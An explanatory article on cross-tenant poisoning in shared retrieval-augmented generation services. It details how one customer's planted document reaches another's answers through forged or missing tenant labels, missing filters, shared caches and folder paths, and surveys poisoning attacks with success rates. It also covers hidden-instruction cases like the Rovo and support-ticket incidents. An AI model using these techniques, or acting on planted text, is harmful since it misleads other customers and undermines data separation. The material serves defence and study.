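# Cross-tenant poisoning of retrieval-augmented generation through uploaded documents

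## How several customers share one retrieval system, and what cross-tenant poisoning is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search fetches passages from a document store and a language model uses them to answer a question. Organisations use it to answer questions about their own handbooks, contracts and records, which a general-purpose model never saw in training. Many vendors sell RAG as an online service, with a single installation holding many customers' documents. Each customer is a tenant, meaning a company, department or workspace whose data must be kept separate from everyone else's on the same system. Cross-tenant poisoning occurs when a document planted by one tenant influences the answers the system gives another.

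A search filter usually separates the tenants. Each stored passage is labeled with its owner, and the search returns only passages owned by the tenant making the query. If the filter fails, the rest of the system keeps working normally, and another tenant's passage enters the model's input in the same form as any other.

### From upload to answer

Suppose a vendor runs a document assistant for several hundred companies. Company B, a wholesaler, is an honest customer. Company A is an account that an attacker has opened. B's finance team uploads its handbook, which says that when a supplier writes in with new bank details, staff must call the supplier on the number already on file before paying anything.

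The software cuts the handbook into chunks of perhaps a few paragraphs each, the smallest units it will store and retrieve. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The software stores the chunk, its embedding and some metadata in a database. *Relevance Is Not Permission* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example PostgreSQL table in which each row holds one chunk's text, its embedding of 1,536 numbers and a required tenant number, which serves as the tenant label. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) describe a design for multi-tenant systems from the software company Red Hat that attaches the label at upload, so that every chunk inherits it from its document. They argue that adding labels afterwards makes accidental mixing of tenants' data more likely.

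Some weeks later, a clerk at B asks the system what to do now that a supplier has sent new bank details. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes how a standard pipeline handles such a question. The system turns the question into an embedding, compares it with the stored embeddings, and retrieves the k most similar items, called the top-k. It combines these with the question in one prompt. The language model then writes an answer, drawing on the retrieved text and on what it learned in training.

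A service with many tenants also needs a metadata filter, which restricts the search to chunks whose tenant label matches the clerk's company. The filter can act during the similarity search or on its results afterwards, and this choice has large practical effects. An example with a store of five chunks and k set to three shows what the filter does. The similarity scores are invented, and a higher score means a chunk is closer to the clerk's question.

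| Chunk | Tenant label | Subject of the text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | A planted "procedure" for changed bank details | 0.91 |
| b1 | B | Ring the supplier on the number on file | 0.86 |
| b2 | B | Who may approve a payment | 0.64 |
| b3 | B | Dates of the payment runs | 0.58 |
| a2 | A | Office opening hours | 0.12 |

With the filter on, the model receives b1, b2 and b3, and the assistant tells the clerk to ring the number on file. Without it, the model receives a1, b1 and b2, which give two procedures for the same situation. One directs the clerk to a contact the attacker controls, and unless the prompt also includes the labels, nothing in it shows which procedure is B's. The model might follow either one or blend them. The planted chunk also pushes b3, one of B's own chunks, out of the top three.

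### Why the documents share a store

The obvious way to prevent this is to give every customer a separate system. According to Arceo and Narsing, each tenant then needs its own vector store (the database of embeddings), model endpoint and tool configurations. The provider's costs grow with the number of tenants, even if those tenants ask no questions, and it has hundreds of small systems to patch and monitor. Sharing just the models cuts the number of deployments from N × M to M, for N tenants and M model endpoints. With 500 tenants and three endpoints, that is three deployments instead of 1,500.

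That arithmetic covers only the models, which a provider can share while still keeping a separate index for each customer. Pooling everyone's chunks in one index adds only the smaller savings in storage and upkeep. Many providers will still find those savings worthwhile, especially if they have many small customers.

According to Arceo and Narsing, tenants can share a model because only the text that goes into its prompt needs to be separated by tenant. They treat the model as untrusted and assume that it may disclose anything it receives, so the separation has to happen before the system assembles the prompt. In a pooled index with no other barrier, the metadata filter is therefore a single point of failure, because no independent safeguard keeps tenants' text separate if it fails.

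### Relevance and permission

In the notation of Arzanipour and colleagues, the retriever is a function R that takes a query q and a knowledge base D and returns a set of documents:

R(q, D) → D_q

There is no user in this expression. Two people who type the same question against the same store get the same documents, whoever they are. Arceo and Narsing put the user back in. For a user u, secure retrieval returns only the set

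{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here d is a document or chunk, θ is the relevance threshold, and P is the access policy, which returns "permit" or "deny" for each pair of user and document. A chunk must pass both the relevance test and the permission test. Chunk a1 is easily relevant enough, but it fails the permission test because B's clerk has no right to read A's files. Chunk b3 is permitted but may not be relevant enough. Real systems mostly take the top k chunks instead of using a fixed threshold, but the permission test stays the same.

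The relevance score cannot replace P, however it is tuned, because the embedding model computes an embedding from the text alone. If A and B each upload the same paragraph, the two copies get the same embedding and therefore the same similarity score for any query. Kumar gives the example of a public FAQ and a confidential board memo, whose paragraphs can have nearby embeddings because they discuss the same thing. In his other example, an employee asks about the timing of bonuses and gets a passage from a pay review meant only for the personnel department. No alarm went off because every component worked as designed.

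Arceo and Narsing also tested the gap with three artificial tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents that overlapped somewhat in topic. For each configuration, they sent 300 questions in which a user from one tenant asked about another tenant's documents. Without a permission check, 98 to 100 percent of these questions retrieved at least one chunk the user had no right to see, and with the check, none did. In a separate benchmark using synthetic embeddings with a similarity of about 0.95 across tenants, retrieval without the check leaked on 52 percent of queries.

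The first of those figures comes from questions designed to retrieve other tenants' documents, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary question would do so by accident. It shows, however, that ranking alone does essentially nothing to prevent such retrieval. Both figures count only the chunks returned, so they don't measure whether a foreign chunk would have changed the model's answer.

Arceo and Narsing guarantee that their checked design returns no unauthorised chunks for any set of queries, but this guarantee depends on assumptions that a real system can violate. The login service must map each user to the right tenant. The ownership label must be correct at upload and unchangeable afterwards. The database must apply the filter it receives.

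For poisoning, the label deserves the most suspicion. P checks whether the clerk may read a chunk, typically based on the chunk's label. It does not check who wrote the text or whether the text is true. If A manages to store a chunk under B's label, P returns "permit" and the filter, working as designed, lets the chunk through.

### Poisoning and leakage

Cross-tenant leakage, the better-known failure, is a breach of confidentiality in which one tenant obtains another tenant's data. For example, tenant A asks the assistant about wholesale prices, and the answer quotes tenant B's confidential price list. Cross-tenant poisoning is a failure of integrity, as when B's clerk asks about bank details and the answer repeats what A planted.

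In both leakage and poisoning, the system retrieves one tenant's chunk in response to another tenant's query. In leakage, the attacker sends the query and receives the victim's text. In poisoning, the victim sends the query and the system retrieves the attacker's text.

Leakage and poisoning often share a cause. If the application doesn't filter queries by tenant, tenant A can read B's documents, and B's answers can draw on A's. A leakage experiment like Arceo and Narsing's therefore provides some evidence about poisoning, because a search that returns one tenant's chunk to another has completed the retrieval half of a poisoning attack, whatever the chunk contains.

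But a flaw can also allow poisoning without letting one customer read another's files, and a false label is the clearest case. If A writes a chunk that carries B's label, the chunk will turn up in B's searches, while A's own searches return nothing of B's. A tester who logs in as A and tries to read B's files would fail, and would record a perfect score even though the poisoned chunk was in B's results.

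Leaks and poisoning also cause different damage. A leak permanently exposes B's prices, but B's staff still get correct answers. Poisoning may not reveal any of B's secrets, but its clerks keep receiving the planted instruction whenever a question matches it, until someone finds and removes the chunk. The missing filter can also cause harm without an attacker, since another customer's genuine returns policy could appear as B's own.

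### What the attacker can do

In this example, the attacker, A, has an ordinary account and can upload documents to it and ask the assistant questions. A cannot access the model's internals, the server, the database or B's account, and has no accomplice among B's staff.

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers on RAG systems by their access to the model and their knowledge of the data behind it. A ranks near the bottom on both scales, close to the type they call the Unaware Observer, who can only send queries and read the outputs, although A also knows the part of the document store that it uploaded. Neither scale covers the permission that matters most here, which is to add text. The paper places attacks on the integrity of the knowledge base at the step where the system embeds and stores documents, which is where added text enters, and the leakage of retrieved content at the step where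 the model responds.

Arceo and Narsing defend against different adversaries: a malicious tenant who crafts queries to extract another tenant's data, a compromised client program that skips the authorisation checks, and a faulty tool that leaks data between tenants. None of them uploads a document to mislead someone else. The design may well stop that attack too, since the filter blocks chunks in both directions, but the experiments did not test it.

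A cannot see B's answers, but it can still guess some of what B's users will ask. Nearly every company has questions about a supplier's bank details, so A can expect someone at B to ask one eventually, even without reading B's handbook. A can also put documents into its own account and see which of them the assistant retrieves for a given question. If the service uses one embedding model for all customers, the results carry over to B fairly well.

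For the attack to succeed, the planted chunk must first get past the filter, for example through a forgotten condition or a false label. It must then rank among the top k for a question B asks, and the model must rely on it when writing the answer. A can influence the ranking and the model's response through the chunk's wording, but getting past the filter depends mostly on mistakes by the provider.

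### The entry in OWASP's list

Security teams often take their vocabulary for these risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (LLM stands for large language model) in August 2026. The relevant entry is LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. According to *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, these weaknesses can let attackers poison retrieval results, extract information or exploit badly separated data. The article's multi-tenant example is about leakage, where attackers may infer things about other customers' documents even when authentication is in place.

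The entry ranked eighth in the previous edition. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the new list, reports that the entry's scope has not changed, and that the ranking is based three quarters on a vote among practitioners and one quarter on a set of 7,714 recorded incidents. Ninth place therefore mostly reflects how practitioners rate the weakness against nine others across all LLM applications, so it is a poor guide to the danger for a provider that pools many customers' uploads in one index.

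OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers poisoned documents and databases shared between tenants, but in separate scenarios. In one, a job applicant hides instructions in a CV, and a screening system follows them. The poisoned document reaches the organisation the applicant sent it to, so it crosses no boundary between tenants. In another, several groups share a vector database, and one group's embeddings are retrieved in response to another group's queries, but the harm OWASP describes is the disclosure of business information.

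In that text, OWASP recommends strict logical and access partitioning of the data in the vector database, which applies directly to the combined problem. It also recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, but a provider with open sign-up cannot follow this as written, because its business is accepting documents from customers who have never vetted one another.

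## How one tenant's upload can reach another tenant's answer

A's planted procedure for changed bank details does B no harm until three conditions hold together:

- Admission: B's search can return the chunk at all.
- Ranking: the chunk lands in the top k for a question that someone at B asks.
- Adoption: the model gives the planted content as its answer.

Research on poisoning usually deals with ranking and adoption only. According to Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlRAG*, that pair goes back to PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, which called them the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Two conditions are enough when a store has one owner, because every search covers every document. Once several tenants share the store, admission comes in front of them:

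P(success) = P(admitted) × P(ranked, if admitted) × P(adopted, if ranked)

Each factor covers only the cases that passed the one before it, so the formula holds even if the three factors are related. If any factor is zero, the attack fails.

### Four routes into B's search

A's chunk can enter B's searches in four ways, depending on where the system loses track of who owns what.

| Route | What goes wrong | Which of B's questions it exposes | Does the same fault show A B's text? |
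|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or missing label | A's chunk carries B's tenant label, or carries none and the filter accepts unlabelled chunks | All of them | Not by itself |
| Missing or wrong filter on B's query | B's search covers the whole store, or another tenant's part of it | Those that pass through the faulty code | Only if A's queries have the fault too |
| Write straight into B's partition | The software stores A's upload in the section reserved for B | All of them | Not unless A can also read there |
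| Shared cache of results | The system reuses results it fetched for A when B asks the same question | Those that A asked recently | Yes, when B asks before A |

After one successful upload with a forged label, every search at B can return the chunk. An attacker can forge the label if, for instance, the upload service accepts the tenant number sent by the uploader's browser without checking it. A chunk with no label can also reach B if the provider wrote the filter to accept unlabelled chunks, perhaps so that every customer can find the provider's help pages. A filter that requires an exact match with B excludes such chunks.

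Without a filter, the search ranks A's chunks together with B's, as in the earlier five-chunk example. A wrong filter can be worse, because if B's request carries A's tenant number, left over from another session, every chunk the model receives comes from A.

Some providers give each tenant a partition, a named section of the database, and limit that tenant's searches to it. The chunk's location, rather than a label, then identifies the tenant it belongs to. If a mistake in the application or a flaw in the database software puts A's upload in B's partition, nothing in B's search will reject it.

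A shared cache can pass one tenant's upload to another even when the labels, filters and partitions are all correct, which makes it easy to overlook. To save time, a system may store recent search results and reuse them when the same question comes up again. Suppose it looks them up by the text of the question alone. Tenant A asks what to do about a supplier's new bank details, and the system correctly returns A's planted chunk and stores the result. When tenant B's clerk asks the same question an hour later, the system skips the search and returns the result stored for A. Even if the planted document is deleted, B can still receive the chunk until the stored result expires.

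*RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial on attacks against RAG, goes through the pipeline stage by stage and lists several of these weak points, though not caches: unauthorised uploads and impersonated sources at intake, unseparated tenants in the index, and permission filters that run too late in the query.

### Why tampering with one's own search is not enough

An attacker might find a way to change the filter on A's own queries, for example by slipping extra search conditions into a field that the application passes along unchecked. A's search would then return B's handbook. That is leakage, and a serious failure, but it does not put A's chunk in front of B. The clerk's query is a separate query with its own filter, and A's tampering leaves that filter as it was. To poison B's answers, A still needs one of the four routes. (If the service shares its cache, A's tampered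 search may also fill the cache, but then the cache is the route.)

The leak would still help A write a better document. A could copy B's terms, supplier names and house style, and could see how the planted chunk ranks against B's real ones. Many RAG systems display the passages behind an answer, and the CtrlRAG attack by Sui and colleagues uses that display to refine a planted document. The attacker tests which words can be replaced without losing rank, tries substitutes that a language model suggests, and keeps the version that ranks highest. With five planted documents per question in MS MARCO, a public collection of millions of web passages, the attack succeeded up to 90 percent of the time on commercial models. On a service that separates its tenants properly, A gets this feedback only from searches over A's own files.

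An attacker may not need a leak from the target system for a planted document to succeed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, had their attacker question the system beforehand about which sources it trusted and where it lacked evidence. On one set of 100 questions, the attack succeeded 82 times with this preparation and 73 times without it, a gap that could be chance. It succeeded 82 times with preparation and 77 without on a second set, and 40 with and 41 without on a third. Their attacker saw only the system's answers, not the documents, so a real leak might help more.

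### How easily a planted chunk ranks

The poisoning studies start with the planted document already inside the searchable store. *Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that the asking user can reach the planted documents and that its success rates depend on this access. None of the experiments described here puts a tenant filter between the attacker and the victim. In the formula, this means they set admission to 1 and measure the rest, so their percentages show how often attacks succeed after the separation between tenants fails, but not how often it fails.

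Under that assumption, getting a planted document ranked highly is usually easy. Zhao and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public collections, planted one document per question, averaging 40 words, and checked whether it reached the top five results. It did for 97 questions on Natural Questions, 100 on HotpotQA and 99 on MS MARCO. The collections hold between 2.7 million and 8.8 million passages, so a large store gave little protection.

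However, these attackers knew the exact question and used it as the document's title. A can guess the subject of B's questions but not their exact wording, so A's success rate would probably be somewhat lower than these near-perfect rates.

A document that ranks highly for its target question may never appear for any other. When Zhao and colleagues planted 100 of their documents at once and asked 100 unrelated questions, none reached the top five results. Tenant B could therefore use the assistant for months without seeing anything odd.

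The attack in *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) needs the search to retrieve two planted documents together, a mostly harmless one that links to the subject and another that carries the payload. On 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site about security, both reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attacks, and at least one did in 36. When Thornton switched from pure embedding search to hybrid search, which also scores how many of the question's words a chunk contains, the two documents appeared together in none of the 50 attacks. When the attacker optimised for word overlap as well as meaning, they appeared together every time, but Thornton ran that test on a sample of only 2,000 posts, where a planted document has far fewer rivals.

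Fan and colleagues later ran Thornton's attack on general-knowledge questions, against a system that also combined keyword and embedding search. Both documents reached the top five about 89 percent of the time. The two studies used different documents, collections and models, so this doesn't refute Thornton's result, but a provider shouldn't rely on hybrid search alone to keep planted text out of the top k.

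Thornton argues that the corpus itself matters, based partly on results from FEVER, a collection built from Wikipedia. The attack's overall success rate on FEVER articles was zero, even though both planted documents reached the results in every trial. Thornton counts an attack as successful only if the documents also stay hidden on harmless questions, and on FEVER they surfaced for nearly all of those too. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has therefore failed, but tenants are not protected, because their searches still return the planted text.

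A smaller test used 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Planted texts that Thornton had tuned for other collections did not appear in the results in any of three attempts. Texts tuned with the vendor system's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three. Three attempts are few, but the difference matters for shared services because a customer like A can usually observe how the provider's embedding model behaves through an ordinary account.

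### How often the model adopts it

Adoption varies much more. PoisonedRAG, which made the threat widely known, had a success rate of 90 percent on standard question sets, according to Thornton, but the original attack planted several passages per question. Recent work mostly allows the attacker a single document. With one passage, Zhao and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded on 34, 33 and 14 percent of questions in their three collections, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues got 67.3 percent with the same attack and one document, averaged over four question sets and three other models.

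Newer attacks give the model a reason to drop the right answer. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, plant a passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer, calls it a misconception and explains the supposed error. They compared it with four earlier designs on eight models and three question sets, always with one planted document and the top five passages. Success for their own attack ran from 31 percent (GPT-5.5 on MS MARCO) to 94 percent (Mistral-7B on HotpotQA). The HotpotQA results for five of the models show how much depends on the pairing of model and attack:

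| What the planted text does | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the right answer | 94% | 61% | 77% | 44% | 49% |
| Presents an "update" | 85% | 57% | 91% | 91% | 49% |
| Gives a direct instruction | 57% | 59% | 99% | 57% | 35% |
| Cites invented experts | 86% | 67% | 72% | 47% | 49% |
| States the wrong answer | 73% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 46% |

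Newer models are not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 followed the direct instruction almost every time, while the older GPT-4o did so in 59 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 resisted the denial better than most but followed the fake update on 91 percent of questions. A provider who tests one attack against one model therefore learns little about other attacks, and the result may not hold after a change of model.

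Much of the attack's success depends on the denial itself. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed it and left only the wrong answer with its supporting text, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 17 percentage points across three question sets and four models.

Zhao and colleagues use a gentler version of the idea. Their document concedes that the correct answer used to be right, then reports an invented correction to the record. They measured ranking and adoption separately. On Natural Questions, the document reached the top five 97 percent of the time, and the model adopted it in 84.5 percent of those cases, for an overall success rate of 82 percent. On MS MARCO, it reached the top five 99 percent of the time, but the overall success rate was only 40 percent, almost entirely because the model adopted the document less often. The model may have had better genuine evidence on MS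 MARCO, since it answered 87 of the 100 questions there correctly before the attack, against 66 on Natural Questions.

A model can't know a company's procedures from training, so only B's own chunks can counter the planted one. A document that claims to update a procedure is also ordinary in a business, where handbooks change. The experiments used trivia with fixed answers, such as the number of episodes in a television season, so applying their results to company procedures is an inference, and the rate could be higher or lower.

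Reported success rates also depend on how researchers count a success. Zhurekbay and colleagues count any response that contains the text of the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues have a second model judge whether the response endorses the wrong answer, so a response that mentions it but rejects it counts as a failure. Both groups tested a direct-instruction attack on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same type of retriever and the same three collections. Zhurekbay and colleagues reported success rates of 84 to 92 percent, while Zhao and colleagues reported 48 to 56 percent. The groups also chose their questions differently and may have worded the attack differently, so scoring probably explains only part of the gap.

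Thornton's comparison of models has a similar problem. He tested five models in 15 scenarios each, using a prompt with both planted documents and five harmless ones. Measuring success by matching patterns and words from the payload, he reports rates from 46.7 percent for GPT-5.3 to 93.3 percent for Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60 percent on that measure, but a judging model found a safety violation in only 6.7 percent of its answers. Matching can count an answer that quotes the planted text without passing on its advice, which is what harms B's clerk.

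#### True documents that mislead

Planted text can mislead the model even if everything in it is true. Fan and colleagues study documents that state a real rule and its limits, but lead the model to apply the rule beyond those limits. In their example, the question is which licence covers most Android software, and the correct answer is Apache 2.0. The planted documents truthfully say that patches to the Linux kernel inside Android fall under GPLv2, and the model then answers GPLv2 for Android as a whole.

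Over 4,000 attempts on three models, this produced the attacker's chosen answer 47.1 percent of the time, including attempts in which the attacker's software failed to build a suitable set of documents. When all the planted documents reached the model, the rate was 71.9 percent. When a model gave the wrong answer, the researchers asked it directly whether the rule applied, and in 76.2 percent of these cases it correctly answered that the rule did not.

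This is a concern for a shared store because a company handbook consists mostly of rules that apply only to that company. Fact-checking wouldn't catch a rule from A's handbook that reached another tenant, because the rule is true for A. Fan and colleagues designed their documents to be misapplied, so ordinary documents that get through a failed filter would presumably mislead less often.

#### A laboratory test in which the model ignored the text

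Eric's own experiment, though very small, suggests the opposite. It used two documents, a refund policy and an attack text, and a simple search that ranked them by shared words. Eric put a marker string in the attack text and recorded whether it appeared in the store, the retrieved chunks, the request to the model and the reply. Five runs had no attack text. In five more, the search did not retrieve it, and in the last five it reached the model, a version of Google's Gemma 4. The model ignored the attack text all five times and gave the correct refund period of 30 days.

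The tracing method is worth copying, because a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the attack failed at admission, ranking or adoption. But the result is weak evidence that models resist planted text. An attack that works 45 percent of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in 20 tries. The five runs also used the same question and attack text, and varied only the random seed. The attack text was an instruction to print certain words, and it ranked below a genuine document that answered the question. Zhao and colleagues found that direct instructions to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 succeeded on 16 to 46 percent of questions, depending on the collection, and that their own "corrected record" attack succeeded on 24 to 74 percent. Five failures are compatible with most of that range.

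### A worked estimate

Some assumed values show how the conditions combine. Take 1,000 targeted queries, meaning questions on the subject that A's document addresses. Let the chance of admission be 0.002, because a rare fault leaves the filter off two queries in every thousand. Let the chance of ranking be 0.9 and that of adoption 0.8, a little below what Zhao and colleagues measured on Natural Questions. Then

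0.002 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.00144

or 1.44 successful attacks per 1,000 targeted queries. Now suppose A has forged B's label. The filter admits the chunk every time, so the chance of admission is 1:

1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

That is 720 per 1,000, a 500-fold increase with the same document and model. A model that adopts planted text half as often would only reduce the 720 to 360.

The figure of 1.44 is an average, and a planted document stays in the store. If the faults occur at random, the chance of at least one success over 1,000 targeted queries is about 76 percent. In practice they are more likely to cluster. If the programmers forgot the filter in one rarely used feature, such as a weekly summary, then admission is 1 for everyone who uses that feature and 0 for everyone else. The same few people would get the poisoned answer repeatedly, and a test of the main search page would not reveal the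 fault.

The admission value is the least certain of the three. Published experiments give ranges for ranking and adoption, but the chance that a filter fails depends on each provider's code, so providers can estimate it only by testing their own systems.

### Reported incidents

Public reports about Atlassian, whose products include the Jira ticket tracker and the Confluence wiki, describe attacks that resemble cross-tenant poisoning but are not cases of it. The Hacker News (2026) covered two disclosed weaknesses in Rovo, the company's AI assistant. In one, the finder extracted a private API key from Confluence. The weakness exposed only data the signed-in victim could already open, and the article states that it was "not a demonstrated tenant-wide authorization bypass". PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which hidden instructions in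 content Rovo reads cause it to send Jira tickets and Confluence documents to an attacker. As in poisoning, planted text steers the assistant, but this attack steals data and does not require a tenant filter to fail.

The closest example is a proof of concept from June 2025. As the software developer Simon Willison summarises it, researchers at Cato CTRL, a threat research team, had an outsider submit a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee of the receiving organisation used an AI tool on the ticket, the tool followed the instructions with the employee's privileges, and could copy data into the ticket or alter records. One party's text therefore changed what an assistant did inside another organisation. This differs from cross-tenant poisoning because support desks are meant to receive tickets from outsiders, whereas A's document should not appear in B's search at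 all.

None of these reports describes one tenant's upload altering another tenant's answers, but that is weak evidence about how often it happens. A victim would see a wrong answer that looks like any other language model mistake, and only the provider could trace it to a chunk from another tenant's document. Flaws in hosted services also leave few public records. Atlassian fixed the API-key flaw on its own servers, and The Hacker News found neither Rovo weakness in the standard public vulnerability catalogues a month later.

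## Labelling documents at upload, and why a forged label defeats the filter

A forged label gets A's chunk past B's filter even when the filter works as designed. The argument runs as follows:

1. For a question from B's clerk, the filter admits a chunk if its tenant label equals the clerk's tenant, say number 207.
2. The label is just a stored value. The 207 on B's own handbook and the 207 that an attacker managed to put on a planted procedure are the same number.
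3. The filter therefore admits both.
4. So the filter keeps foreign text out of B's answers only as long as nobody outside B can get 207 written on a chunk.

In symbols, let L(d) be the label on chunk d, and O(d) the tenant that really supplied it. The filter tests whether L(d) = B, but the clerk needs O(d) = B. The chunks that can poison B through a false label are

{ d : L(d) = B and O(d) ≠ B }

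A stricter filter doesn't shrink this set, because the filter reads only L. Control over who writes labels does.

Any permission system has this weakness, including an ordinary file server. But someone who opens a misfiled document on a file server usually sees a file name, an author and perhaps another company's letterhead. Most of this information is gone by the time a chunk of the document reaches the model.

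A second filter doesn't help against a forged label if it reads the same label. Arceo and Narsing's design filters again after retrieval, even if the database already filtered during the search. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does the same in its running example, an officer who may see some claims and not others. The second pass is useful when a filter fails to run. If each pass fails independently on two queries in a thousand, both fail on four in a million. But when the label is forged, both passes compare 207 with 207 and let the chunk through, and adding more checks of the same label wouldn't change that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accordingly rates metadata filtering as adequate for regulated data only "with metadata-integrity assurance".

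### What the guarantee assumes

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee for their design depends on four assumptions, numbered A1 to A4. Dropping them one at a time shows how much each one matters.

A1 is that the login service maps each access token to the right tenant. If it maps the token of B's clerk to A, the filter returns only A's chunks to the clerk, which is both leakage and poisoning. If it instead maps A's token to B during an upload, the software correctly labels the document with the tenant it was given, and A's text enters the store as B's. This second mistake does more lasting damage, because fixing the login service ends the wrong searches at once but leaves the wrongly labelled chunks in the store until someone finds them.

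Under A2, the system assigns ownership metadata at ingestion (the step that takes in, cuts up and stores a document), and the metadata is immutable afterwards. Without immutability, anyone who can edit a label can move a chunk into B's results. But if the upload service accepts A's claim to be B and then locks the field, the false label satisfies the wording of A2 and the planted chunk is permanent. The guarantee holds only if the label is true when the system first writes it, which depends on where the upload service gets the value.

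A3 differs in being pessimistic. Under it, the model may leak anything it receives. A provider who drops A3 relies on the model to distinguish between customers' texts, for example by instructing it to use only the current customer's documents. Arceo and Narsing state the assumption for leakage, and the matching assumption for poisoning is that the model may treat anything it receives as true. The adoption rates in the poisoning experiments give good reason to make that assumption.

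A4 is that the vector database correctly applies the filter it receives. If it doesn't, even accurate labels give no protection during the search, and only a later check can remove other tenants' chunks.

Arceo and Narsing also exclude a compromised server process and an insider with access to the infrastructure. Both could write whatever labels they liked.

### How a label becomes wrong

The simplest fault is an upload service that accepts the tenant number in the request without checking it. Programmers can introduce this fault without noticing when a web form includes a tenant field for display and the service stores whatever value is submitted.

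#### Folders and file names

Some products derive the label from where the file is stored. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a managed RAG service called AI Search, which it launched as AutoRAG. Its April 2025 announcement, *Metadata filtering and multitenancy support in AutoRAG*, tells developers to give each tenant its own folders and to apply a folder filter to each query. In its example, a search for a customer's contract is limited to the folder "customer-a/contracts/".

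The service gets the folder from the file's storage path and saves it as metadata, so the uploader never types a label. But the developer's upload code chooses the path, and therefore the label. Cloudflare's *Create multitenancy*, an older guide to the product, recommends that developers enforce folder separation during upload or indexing. If their code takes the whole path from the request, or builds it from a file name without removing folder separators, A may be able to place a document in B's folder, and the service would then label it as B's.

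The newer guide, Cloudflare's *Multitenancy*, recommends a separate instance for each tenant, with its own storage and index. It presents the shared instance with a filter as the simplest setup for many small tenants. Separate instances don't depend on a folder filter, but the upload code must still send each document to the right instance.

#### Accompanying metadata files

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building AI applications, includes a managed document store called Knowledge Base. Barking Iguana's *Metadata Filtering for Multi-Tenant Retrieval*, an independent developer's guide, describes how to label documents kept in Amazon's S3 storage. Each document has a small sidecar file with the same name plus the ending ".metadata.json". The sidecar lists attributes such as tenant, access level and owning team, and each becomes a field that a search can filter on. The developer's ingestion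 pipeline writes both files.

The sidecar therefore contains whatever tenant label the pipeline put there, and its security depends on who else can write to that storage location. If customers upload directly to that location under file names they choose, one could upload a document with a sidecar naming another tenant. The false sidecar would remain if the pipeline writes one only when none exists, but a pipeline that always writes its own sidecar last would overwrite it.

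#### Missing labels

Labels can also be missing. Cloudflare's folder filter works only on data indexed on or after 21 April 2025, so a developer who added tenants to an older store had to re-index it first. An exact-match filter excludes chunks without a tenant tag, but a filter that rejects only chunks tagged as another tenant's lets them through. Barking Iguana's advice that the pipeline should treat a missing tag as a hard failure is therefore sound, although its claim that no filter can exclude an untagged chunk is too strong.

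Bedrock can also read a list of permitted users for each document. According to Barking Iguana, this option fails closed. If the service can't extract a document's permissions from a connected source such as SharePoint, it returns the document to nobody. If developers supply the lists themselves, it doesn't ingest a document that has no entry.

#### Labels that mean "everyone"

A provider often needs a "shared" label for its own help pages. Forging that label is more useful to an attacker than forging tenant B's, because a shared document reaches every tenant at once. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, points out that access control struggles against malicious instructions in low-classification documents, because users are entitled to retrieve them.

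In many companies, "public" is a sensitivity level meaning that anyone in the company may read the document. If the software mistakenly treats it as permission for all tenants, a customer who marks an upload "public" shares it with every other tenant, probably without knowing.

#### Later changes and copies

A label can become outdated after upload. Suppose A and B share a project workspace, and its documents carry a label that lets both companies' searches retrieve them. The project ends, but nobody changes the labels. If A can still edit the documents, its edits still reach B's answers. Correcting this requires rewriting the label on every chunk of every affected document, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists as a weakness of metadata filtering. If the relabelling job stops halfway, some chunks keep the old label.

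Systems that keep metadata and embeddings in separate stores also have a short delay between updating one and updating the other. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured a mean delay of 3.54 milliseconds between a metadata update and the matching vector update, which grew under heavy load. A delay that short matters little for poisoning, but an update that succeeds in one store and fails in the other matters more, because it leaves the two inconsistent until someone repairs them.

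A user can also introduce a false label by editing a document. An application might let users correct a document's title and tags through an update request, and save every field the request contains. If those fields include the tenant label, the user can change it, even if the upload form was secure.

Re-indexing and copying may be the most common causes, though nobody seems to have counted them. When a provider changes its embedding model, it has to recompute every embedding, and the migration script may copy the text but leave out the metadata, or fill an empty tenant field with a default. Barking Iguana notes that filters refer to label values as plain strings, so renaming a value makes them return empty results without an error. Empty results are at least safe, and the customer will complain about them, but nobody will complain if a default value happens to belong to a real tenant.

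### Experiments with wrong labels

The best-known numbers on corrupted labels come from Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, a different paper from his *Semantic Chameleon*. A hybrid system combines embedding search with a knowledge graph, which links chunks to the people, suppliers and systems they mention. The search finds ten chunks that the user may read, and the software then follows the names in those chunks to other chunks that mention them. In Thornton's test system, with 1,000 artificial documents and four tenants, only the search step checked permissions. As a result, 334 of 350 ordinary questions retrieved at least one item the user had no right to see. When Thornton checked the label of every item reached through the graph, the number of such questions fell to zero.

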